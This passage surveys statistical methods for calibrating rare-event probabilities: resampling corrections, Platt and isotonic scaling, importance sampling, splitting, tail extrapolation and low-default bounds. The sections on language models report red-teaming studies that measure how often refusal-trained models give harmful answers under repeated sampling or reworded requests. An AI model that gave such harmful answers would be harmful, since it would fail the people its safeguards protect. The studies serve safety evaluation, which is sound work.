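Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on five real, public datasets using two tree-based methods, random forests and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. With gradient boosting after SMOTE, the formula raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression on held-back cases reduced it to 0.026.

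Liu's explanation is that SMOTE alters the distribution of events, but two other things probably contributed. Gradient boosting had an ECE of 0.082 even without SMOTE, so perfectly undoing SMOTE would still have left most of the error. SMOTE also seems to have inflated the tree-based models' probabilities much less than the formula assumes. On the dataset with the rarest events, 34 among 2,417 cases, ECE averaged 0.395 after undersampling but only 0.019 after SMOTE. The formula divides the odds by 70 there, which is far too much for scores that are only slightly inflated. But for logistic regression, SMOTE had inflated the odds by roughly the amount the formula assumes.

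Liu calls SMOTE's harm to calibration small, and on average across the five datasets it was, with ECE rising from 0.052 to 0.061. But only one dataset had rare events, with a base rate of 1.4%. In the other four, events made up 24% to 35% of cases. On the rare-event dataset, forecasting zero for every case would have given an ECE of 0.014, lower than the 0.019 after SMOTE. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.004, but this does not show that the individual probabilities were accurate, because the calibration split held only about eight events and forecasting the base rate for every case would also give an ECE near zero.

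Liu attributes the ECE of 0.395 mainly to the small training set, because a balanced random subsample of about 50 cases gave almost the same ECE, 0.397. Drawing a balanced subsample is also undersampling, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of undersampling from the effect of a small training set. The formula would turn a typical output of 41% into about 1%, close to the base rate, but Liu tested corrections only on the SMOTE models.

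### Do models underestimate the probability of events?

The main argument for rebalancing to improve probabilities, rather than classifications, comes from Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*. They argue that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of events, even when overall calibration looks good. Their remedy is to draw many balanced samples, fit and calibrate a model on each, and average the results. They say this drastically improves performance on events without greatly affecting overall calibration.

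The trouble lies in judging the forecasts on events alone. A perfectly calibrated model gives its events an average probability of

Σp² / Σp

where the sums run over all cases, because a case with probability p is an event a fraction p of the time. This equals 100% only if every probability is 0 or 1. In the 20,000-case example it is 7.3%. Someone who looked only at the 20 events would see an average forecast of 7.3% for things that all happened and might conclude that the model badly underestimates risk. Yet among the 100 cases with a forecast of 12%, exactly 12 were events.

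A Brier score restricted to events misleads in the same way. Here are the calibrated forecasts next to the uncorrected outputs of the model that kept 1% of the non-events:

| Forecast | Average for events | Brier score, events only | Brier score, all cases | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 7.3% | 0.86 | 0.0009 | 20 |
| Undersampled, uncorrected | 63% | 0.27 | 0.0097 | 748 |

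The undersampled model looks far better when scored on events alone, although it predicts 37 times too many events. Its Brier score on all cases is ten times worse, but this is easy to overlook because the absolute increase is less than 0.01. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues raise the same objection to a later paper by Wallace and Dahabreh, noting that a lower Brier score among events means only that their predicted probabilities are closer to 1.

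Heavily penalized models do underestimate the probability of an event in high-risk cases, because they pull all their probabilities toward the base rate. To detect this, an analyst has to group cases by forecast, not by outcome. A model fitted to one small balanced sample is also noisy. Bagging, which averages models fitted to different random samples, reduces this noise by bringing discarded non-events back into use. An analyst can keep that benefit without inflating the probabilities by applying the undersampling formula to each model's output before averaging, provided the formula works for that type of model. Bagging does not make up for the scarcity of events, though, because the events are much the same in every sample.

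Anyone who needs a yes-or-no classification can lower the threshold without rebalancing the data. In *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) bag models on samples with the natural proportions, then classify a case as an event if its probability exceeds the base rate. They prove that with the true probabilities, this rule maximizes the average of the share of events and the share of non-events that the classifier gets right. Rebalancing is an indirect way to apply the same rule, because when events and non-events are equally frequent in training, g exceeds 50% exactly when p exceeds the base rate.

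Van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw this equivalence in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, about 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 50%, models trained on the original data detected only about 30% of the malignant tumors. Either lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the base rate in the training data, or rebalancing the data raised detection to between 69% and 75%. Only rebalancing inflated the predicted probabilities. Using those inflated probabilities at thresholds of 30% or higher would have sent so many women to specialized surgery that referring nobody would have been better.

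### Recalibrating a model that is already good

Some supporters of this view would also hesitate to recalibrate a model trained on undistorted data. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on a collection of two-class problems, with five methods of recalibration. The study was not about rare events. These are the results for log loss with four of the methods:

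| Method | Share of instances improved | Average change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 67.1% | −13.7% |
| Venn-Abers | 63.2% | −14.2% |
| Platt scaling | 49.8% | −9.8% |
| Isotonic regression | not given | slight increase |

(The fifth method, Pearsonify, markedly increased log loss.)

Platt scaling helped about half the time, but it lowered log loss by almost 10% on average, so its gains must have been larger than its losses. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, but generally harmed CatBoost, a strong form of gradient boosting. CatBoost and two other leading models, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked ahead of all their recalibrated versions by log loss. TabPFN, another strong model, did better with beta calibration.

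Recalibration may not fully explain the worse results. As Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge, the recalibrated models also trained on fewer cases, because some were held back for calibration. With 20 events, holding back a quarter of the data would leave about 15 events to train the model and five to fit the recalibration curve.

Even without that cost, fitting a curve to a good model can make it worse. By a standard approximation, each fitted parameter adds about 0.5 to the total log loss on a new dataset of the same size, so Platt scaling adds about 1. If all probabilities are small and wrong by a factor c, correcting them saves

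(number of events) × (c − 1 − ln c)

With 20 events and probabilities ten times too low, the saving is 28, so recalibration is clearly worthwhile. If the probabilities are instead 20% too high, the saving is only 0.35, and Platt scaling does more harm than good on average. The break-even points are about 28% too low and 35% too high. With 200 events, they are about 10% too low and 10% too high.

It is hard to know which side of the break-even point a model is on, because 20 events cannot reliably show whether its probabilities are 20% or 50% too high. The analyst therefore has to rely largely on how the model was built. A known k justifies a correction that 20 events could not improve on. The analyst has reason to leave the probabilities alone if the model is well specified and was trained on undistorted data.

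## The case for taking small probabilities from simulation, extrapolation or bounds

Leaving a model's probabilities alone avoids adding error, but it adds no information about the cases that matter most. In the 20,000-case example, a Platt curve, a merged isotonic step and the model's own scores can each assign a different small risk to the lowest 9,000 cases. Those cases include no events, so the labels cannot be used to tell which risk is closest to the truth. People who hold the fourth view conclude that the probability must come from outside the labelled data, through simulation, extrapolation or an upper bound.

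### Importance sampling

Simulation works when somebody can run the process that produces the outcomes. A hospital can't do this with a patient, but a developer can give a language model the same prompt a million times. The answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. Plain repetition soon becomes impractical as the event gets rarer, because its precision also depends on the number of events. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative error of 10% takes 100 events, and therefore 100 billion runs.

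Importance sampling instead runs an altered process, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It corrects for the change by giving each event y the weight

p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is the probability of that outcome in the original process and q(y) its probability in the proposal. The estimate is the sum of the events' weights divided by the number of runs. It is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every form of the event that the original can.

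Suppose an event can happen by route A, with a probability of 0.008%, or by route B, with a probability of 0.002%, for a total of 0.01%. In 500 plain runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing no events. A good proposal makes each route 5,000 times as likely, which raises their probabilities to 40% and 10%. Then 500 runs produce about 250 events, each with a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 0.01%. Its relative standard error is 4.5%, and it would take 5 million plain runs to get the same precision.

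For a language model, the proposal is a modified version of the same model. The weight of an answer is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the proposal's, so small differences compound. If the original's probability is 10% higher at each of 50 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.1^50, or about 117.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a language model would output a given token. They used three small models with one to four layers. The models always gave their most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts, which were strings of random tokens. The true probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion prompts, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always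 have returned zero. Two forms of importance sampling did best.

The runner-up split the model's activations (the numbers computed on the way to an output) into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, instead of searching for prompts that trigger the target token. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton still consider such methods promising because importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes infeasible. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to an input. No practical sampling method would find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

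### From random prompts to random answers

Later studies fixed the prompt and let the answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it drew 10,000 random answers to each. By sampling from proposal distributions that produced harmful answers more often, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

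The evidence for this accuracy is weakest for the rarest answers. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which contain one event on average if the probability is 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no event in the reference sample. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

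Labelling errors also limit the method. A second language model judged which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could consist entirely of such mistakes, which more samples would not correct. The method also requires access to the tested model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate accurately, mainly the appearance of a given token somewhere in a text. Even a text without the token helps estimate how often it appears, because the model computes the token's probability at every step. This gave reliable reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

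They measure error in orders of magnitude, as |log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|, and report the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero has infinite error, so if the true probability is p, plain sampling needs about 3/p runs to reach a value of 1, by the rule of three.

For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, plain sampling needed about 92 million runs to reach that target, while the new method needed about 1,100. With 128 runs per estimate, the new method's error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15, on 60 events rarer than 1 in 10 million. These figures exclude the 38,400 runs used to train each proposal. Including training, the method was still over 800 times as efficient on average for such rare tokens.

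The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, plain sampling needed at most 196 times as many runs as the method, and for four of the five such events it took less computation once training was included. A factor of 15 is also a large error compared with what labelled data can achieve, since 20 events determine a base rate to within a factor of about 1.6. Simulation is therefore worth the computation mainly when the data contain no events.

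### Proposals that miss a route

The main objection to importance sampling is that a proposal can make the event common without making its usual route more likely. In the two-route example, suppose the proposal raises route B from 0.002% to 50% but leaves route A at 0.008%. In 96% of attempts of 500 runs each, about 250 events occur, all by route B, and the estimate is 0.002%, five times too low. In the other 4%, route A also occurs, usually once. That event has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many attempts.

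Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal. With N runs, the squared relative error is

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / N

where r is the share of runs that produce the event, and χ² measures how far the mix of events under the proposal departs from the mix in the original process. In the example, r is 0.5 for both proposals, so the first term is 1. The second term is zero for the good proposal and about 8,000 for the bad one. The bad proposal's relative error is therefore 400%, hardly better than the 447% of 500 plain runs.

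A typical attempt does not reveal this problem. By Kish's formula, 250 events with equal weights have an effective sample size of 250, which looks excellent. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen routes can make the true variation in the weights arbitrarily large even when the observed weights show no sign of a problem.

One way to reduce this danger is to keep the proposal close to the original model. Angell and colleagues blend the two models, and Yang and colleagues penalize departures from the original during training. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot recover routes that the search has systematically missed.

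A better defense is that importance sampling mostly errs by underestimating. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the true probability, however poor the proposal distribution. No similar calculation gives an upper bound. Importance sampling can show that a failure is more common than the developer hoped, but a low estimate may only mean that the proposal distribution missed the main way the failure happens.

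### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the event in stages. It requires a score for how close each run came to the event, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which defines the event. The rare probability is then a product of larger ones:

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The analyst starts with 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The analyst then varies the copies at random, while preserving the original distribution above the current level, and moves to the next level. If the copies become effectively independent, the relative error is 9.5% for each estimated factor and 23% for the product of all six. Plain simulation would need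 18.5 million runs to match the error of these 6,000.

Splitting can also miss one route to the event if the runs that score highest early on all follow another. Some events have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent deleting important data, where there may be no way to measure how close the agent is to doing so before it happens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problems. Text is hard to vary by small amounts, so they varied the activations. Their score was the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative when the target does not rank first. To keep the activations realistic, they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to observed ones. The result is therefore partly an extrapolation, and they attribute some of their worst underestimates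 to a poor fit in the distribution's tail.

In this comparison, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had ranked it first, but only after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. This adjustment is impossible in practice because the true probabilities are unknown. Of the other two methods, splitting was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombining activations did better under a heavy penalty for underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. The reference values were also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four events, which gives a relative error of 48%.

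### Extrapolating from less extreme cases

When nobody can rerun the process, milder cases may still show how quickly the risk falls as severity increases. This requires the event to be an extreme value of something measured on a scale. For example, a river may have flooded only twice on record, but the record will include many high water levels that fell short of a flood.

Extreme value theory describes how the probabilities of such levels decline. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review its central result, which holds for most well-known distributions. Above a high enough threshold u, measurements X approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

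P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high values remain fairly likely, while a negative γ means there is a highest possible value. At γ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential decline. The analyst fits σ and γ to the k measurements above the threshold, out of n in total. Multiplying the formula by k/n then gives the probability of exceeding any level x above the threshold.

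Suppose 200 of 20,000 measurements exceed the threshold and the fitted γ is 0. The probability of exceeding a level 8σ above the threshold is then 0.01 × e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 300,000. But γ has a standard error of about (1 + γ)/√k, which is 0.07 here. With σ unchanged, exceeding that level is 14 times as likely if the true γ is two standard errors higher, and impossible if it is two standard errors lower.

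Engelke and colleagues call k the effective sample size, and its choice involves a compromise. A lower threshold gives more measurements to fit, but the formula is less accurate there. The normal distribution shows how large both errors can be. Its γ is 0 in the limit, but at any actual threshold its tail falls faster than an exponential. Here is what happens if an analyst fits an exponential tail to 20,000 normal measurements and extrapolates to a level with a true probability of one in a million:

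| Threshold | Measurements above it | Systematic error | 95% range of random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,000 | 65 times too high | within a factor of 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 200 | 8 times too high | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 20 | 2.5 times too high | 14 |

The lowest threshold gives an estimate with little random error but a large systematic error. Fitting γ as well would reduce the systematic error but increase the random error.

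Critics object that nobody can test the shape of a tail where there are no data. Engelke and colleagues agree that such regions contain no information and that any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. They defend the assumption of a Pareto tail as mild and well supported by theory, whereas flexible machine-learning models can behave arbitrarily outside their training data. That is a good reason to prefer the Pareto tail to a neural network's extrapolation. But the analyst still needs another way to decide how high the threshold must be, and a tail fitted to moderate water levels will not account for a change of mechanism, such as a levee that gives way at a certain height.

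### Forecasting rare outputs at deployment scale

An analyst can partly test an extrapolation by fitting it to a small sample and checking it on a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for unwanted answers from language models. A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts before users send it billions. Even if no test prompt produces the unwanted answer, some prompts are more likely to produce it than others. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's probability of producing the answer its elicitation probability, which gives the analyst a graded measurement instead of a yes-or-no label. In most of their misuse tests, they computed it as the model's probability of giving one specific harmful answer.

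They transform each elicitation probability p into −log(−log p), then fit a straight line relating the ten highest values in the test set to the log of the share of prompts that score higher. The line implies that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

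Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed values. The ten highest values thus seem to contain information about the tail that the bulk of the data obscures, but a forecast based on ten values varies a good deal from one test set to the next.

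These results support extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating over six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they did not check for each forecast whether the top ten values already followed the straight line.

They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which may be the weaker assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results, but they used 30% of their prompts to predict the other 70%, which is a weak test of extrapolation.

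### Upper bounds for loans that never default

Some banks have no process to simulate and no graded measurement to extrapolate from. A portfolio of loans to governments or other banks can go years without a default, yet the lender needs a default probability for each borrower. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) propose using an upper confidence bound. They assume only that defaults are independent and that the lender has ranked its borrowers correctly.

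Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, with no defaults. Grade A cannot be riskier than the other two, so the most cautious assumption is that all three are equally risky. This allows the bank to pool all 800 borrowers. For grade B it pools B and C, or 700 borrowers, and for grade C it has only that grade's 300. With m pooled borrowers and a confidence level c, the bound is

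1 − (1 − c)^(1/m)

At 95% this is almost exactly the rule of three. The last column below adds up the bounds over all the borrowers:

| Confidence level | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C | Implied number of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.23% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% | 5.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 0.98% | 2.28% | 11.6 |

The choice of confidence level changes every figure tenfold, and the data provide no basis for choosing it. Pluto and Tasche say only that levels below 95% seem more appropriate. Correlated defaults raise the bounds further. With the lowest correlation that the Basel II international banking rules use for companies, the 95% bound for grade C rises from 0.99% to 2.78%.

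The differences between grades also depend only on how many borrowers the bank can pool, so they reveal little about the borrowers. Grades A and B get nearly the same figure because B and C make up most of the pool for A. Pooling can even raise an upper bound. In the 20,000-case example, pooling the 9,000 lowest-scoring cases with all the others, which include 20 events, raises the 95% upper bound from 0.033% to 0.145%. The method suits small grades in portfolios with almost no defaults, but it makes poor use of a good ranking when the events are concentrated among the highest scores.

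A more basic objection is that a bound is not an estimate. A bank that used the 95% bounds as probabilities would expect five defaults in a portfolio that has had none. A regulator may want that caution. Basel II requires a margin of conservatism that grows with the likely error, and Britain's financial regulator required banks to base such estimates on the upper end of a confidence interval. But the bounds are not calibrated, and a bank that used them to price loans would charge too much.

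Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, answers this objection and the complaint that the confidence level is arbitrary. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. Tasche proves that these bounds are also percentiles of a Bayesian posterior distribution whose prior gives slightly more weight to high default rates. A bank can therefore use the average of a posterior distribution instead of choosing a percentile. With a uniform prior, which Platt's softened targets also use, the average in this example is 2/1,002, or 0.20%.

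The average is a proper estimate and needs no confidence level, but it depends on the prior, especially when there are no defaults. For 800 borrowers without a default, the uniform prior gives 1/802, or 0.125%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that. Tasche cites researchers who take the prior from expert judgment or from other data. If similar portfolios suggested a default rate of 0.05%, and the bank gave that figure as much weight as 2,000 of its own borrowers, its estimate would be 1/2,800, or 0.036%. Most of the information in that estimate would come from the other portfolios.

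## Whether a curve fitted to few events holds in the tail

The four views first disagree about whether a curve fitted to a few dozen events still holds at scores where almost none of those events lie. The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression depends on which has the smaller error in that range. Platt scaling fits a curve of fixed shape, and if that shape is wrong, more data won't correct it. Isotonic regression lets the data determine the shape, which introduces random error that only more events can reduce.

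In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, events are dense at a score of 1 and sparse at −1, and the isotonic error shrinks with the cube root of the number of events. Suppose that the true relation is not quite logistic, so that even the best Platt curve is wrong by a fixed percentage at the score in question. Combining this with the curve's random error gives the number of events in the calibration set at which isotonic regression becomes more accurate:

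| Platt curve's error from its wrong shape | Events needed at a score of 1 | Events needed at a score of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 14 | about 115 |
| 20% | about 280 | about 2,100 |
| 10% | about 2,300 | about 17,500 |

With 20 events, isotonic regression is better than a Platt curve at a score of 1 only if the logistic shape is wrong by more than about 45% there, and at a score of −1 only if it is wrong by more than 80%. A Platt curve can therefore be badly wrong in the tail and still be the better of the two. If the error from the logistic shape is half as large, isotonic regression needs about eight times as many events to do better, so no fixed number of events marks when to switch to it.

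### A threshold of 2,000 cases

In work from 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, recalibrated boosted decision trees on eight two-class problems. They repeatedly doubled the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, ran ten trials for each problem, and averaged the squared error. Recalibration helped even with very small sets. Platt scaling had lower error than isotonic regression up to about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression overfitted the smaller sets.

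The logistic shape happened to suit these models. Boosting gives extra weight to cases that earlier trees misclassified, which pushes its outputs away from 0 and 1. On all eight problems, the reliability diagram had an S shape that a logistic curve can straighten. With only 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression seemed to do slightly better than Platt scaling for six other kinds of model, including neural networks and Naive Bayes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana think the logistic shape was probably wrong for those models. So the threshold varied with the model even in their own experiments.

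It transfers even less well to rare events. In a balanced problem, 2,000 cases include about 1,000 events. In one of the eight problems, picking out the letter O from the rest of the alphabet, only 3% of cases were events, so 2,000 cases would include about 60. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would include about two, and an analyst would need a million cases to get 1,000 events. The letter problem also had little influence on the average squared error, because Brier scores are much smaller when events are rare.

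An analyst with 20,000 cases and 20 events who applied the threshold literally would choose isotonic regression, even though the data contain perhaps a hundredth of the events that method needs.

### A simulation that separates cases from events

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, by the three researchers who ran the wildfire study, varies the base rate as well as the number of cases. It starts by proving the result mentioned earlier, that standard Platt scaling, with the raw probability as its input, cannot repair a perfect model after undersampling. If the analyst kept a share k of the non-events and the model's output g is exactly right for the reduced data, the true log odds are

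log(p/(1 − p)) = log k + log(g/(1 − g))

This is linear in the log odds of g but not in g, so no slope and intercept on the raw scale can match it.

In the 20,000-case example, a perfect model trained on all the events and 1% of the non-events gives the three groups probabilities of 1.1%, 24% and 93%. Standard Platt scaling turns these into 0.026%, 0.13% and 12.9%, while the correct values are 0.011%, 0.32% and 12%. The lowest probability is more than twice its correct value, and the middle one is less than half. A dataset a thousand times larger with the same frequencies would give the same curve.

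A second proof covers a case in which standard Platt scaling is correct. Boosted trees and random forests tend to push their outputs toward 50%. If the true probability in the reduced data is a logistic function of the output, 1/(1 + exp(−c(g − m))), then the true log odds are linear in g and equal log k − cm + cg. Whether the two-parameter curve is correct therefore depends on the kind of model, which an analyst with 20 events has to know in advance.

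Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford then simulated cases with known probabilities at base rates of 0.22%, 2.1% and 11%. They fitted each correction to 100,000 cases and to 1,000,000 cases, and compared the corrected probabilities with the true ones on a million new cases. They did not train any models. Instead they defined four sets of outputs directly: one perfect, one pushed toward 50%, one pushed toward 0 and 100%, and one with random noise. Here are the results for the perfect outputs, sorted by the expected number of events in the calibration set. Each error is the root mean squared error as a percentage of the base rate:

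| Events | Cases | Standard Platt | Platt on log odds | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 100,000 | 20% | 8% | 37% |
| 2,080 | 100,000 | 15% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 2,200 | 1,000,000 | 18% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 11,090 | 100,000 | 8% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 20,800 | 1,000,000 | 15% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 110,900 | 1,000,000 | 8% | 0.4% | 3% |

These results show both kinds of error. With ten times the data, the error of standard Platt scaling fell from 20% to 18% at the lowest base rate and hardly changed at the other two base rates. The error of isotonic regression fell by factors of 2.0, 2.8 and 1.9, where the cube-root rule predicts a factor of 2.2.

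The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that the number of events matters more than the number of cases. Isotonic regression had an error of about 20% both with 2,080 events among 100,000 cases and with 2,200 events among a million. It overtook standard Platt scaling somewhere between 2,200 and 11,000 events. No threshold in the number of cases fits these results, because isotonic regression was slightly behind with a million cases at the lowest base rate but ahead with 100,000 at the highest.

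The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. At the middle base rate, the error of Platt scaling on log odds rose from 1.0% to 1.6% when the data grew tenfold, an increase that must be due to chance.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the outputs, so its results were identical for the two systematically distorted models. The ranking of the other methods depended on the distortion. Standard Platt scaling generally did best when outputs were pushed toward 50%. When they were pushed toward 0 and 100%, Platt scaling on log odds did exactly as badly as the standard version does in the table, because the log odds of those outputs are a linear function of the perfect model's outputs. The undersampling formula is exact for a perfect model, but on these outputs its error was four times the base rate in the setting with the rarest events.

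With random noise in the outputs, the formula and the fitted log-odds curve were about equally accurate at 220 events, and both had errors of about 28% of the base rate. With more events, the curve was slightly more accurate. Since the formula needs no events, this gives some support to the third view, but only if the model's errors have no systematic pattern.

The choice of input can also mislead an analyst comparing models. After standard Platt scaling, the outputs pushed toward 50% had a lower log loss than the perfect ones, so the analyst would have preferred the distorted model.

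### A smooth curve between the two

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford recommend, as a compromise, a logistic generalized additive model fitted to the log odds of the model's output. It replaces the straight line with a smooth curve and penalizes bends, so the curve stays nearly straight unless the data support a bend. They would use it unless there is reason to think standard Platt scaling would have suited the model without undersampling.

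Their results show what this flexibility costs and what it gains. The straight line is right for the perfect outputs and wrong for those pushed toward 0 and 100%:

| Events | Line is right: line | Line is right: smooth curve | Line is wrong: line | Line is wrong: smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 8% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2,080 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 15% | 6% |
| 2,200 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 18% | 17% |
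| 11,090 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 8% | 2% |
| 20,800 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 15% | 5% |
| 110,900 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8% | 1.5% |

With 220 events, the smooth curve more than doubled the error when the line was right and did not reduce it when the line was wrong. With 11,000 or more, it did not increase the error when the line was right and reduced it by two thirds or more when the line was wrong. With about 2,000 events, the smooth curve helped a great deal at a base rate of 2.1% but hardly at all at 0.22%. The number of events is evidently not the only thing that matters, and the events probably also have to lie where the curve bends.

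Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford acknowledge that the method was weaker when the base rate and the calibration set were both small. Their smallest calibration set had 11 times as many events as the 20-event example, so the recommendation does not extend to analysts with a few dozen events. For them, the straight line on log odds is safer, though it may be wrong.

A test on real data fits this pattern. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize one type of forest cover, which made up 7% of cases, and kept about a tenth of the non-events for training. The calibration set had about 6,400 cases, of which about 460 were events. Total log loss on the test set was 493 for both the line and the smooth curve on log odds, 500 for the undersampling formula, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for standard Platt scaling.

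These experiments still provide little evidence about the far tail. In the rarest setting, the formula that generated the data gave true risks from about 0.013% to 14%. Root mean squared error measures absolute distance, so cases with risks of several percent contribute most of the error. A method that estimated 0.04% for cases with a true risk of 0.013% would be wrong by a factor of three, but the figures in both tables would barely change.

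### Language models that forecast world events

Developers now apply the same corrections to language models that forecast news events. These systems search for articles about a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, and return a probability. Developers fit or choose a correction mainly from questions with common outcomes, then apply it to every forecast, including very low ones.

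In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. For an event with a true probability of 85%, a model may give 60%. To correct this, they multiply the log odds of the final forecast by √3 (about 1.73), a value other researchers had proposed for combining several experts' forecasts. They call this Platt scaling, but they fix the slope in advance and leave out the intercept, so the correction needs no data and cannot overfit the benchmark.

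Such a slope makes modest changes near 50% and enormous ones near zero:

| Forecast | After a slope of √3 | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% | 157 |

The test set was 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues also fitted corrections to data, both on the same benchmark (leaving out the question at hand) and on a different one:

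| Correction | Fixed in advance | Learned on the same benchmark | Learned on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

When the training questions came from another benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement over 0.1140, while isotonic regression kept about a seventh. The free-form curve therefore carried over poorly to new questions, in addition to having random error.

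A year later, the same slope made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the same group, applied the slope to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. On 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, with the two sets weighted equally, the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The significance tests compared the slope with the paper's own method, not with the uncorrected forecasts, so chance may account for some of this rise.

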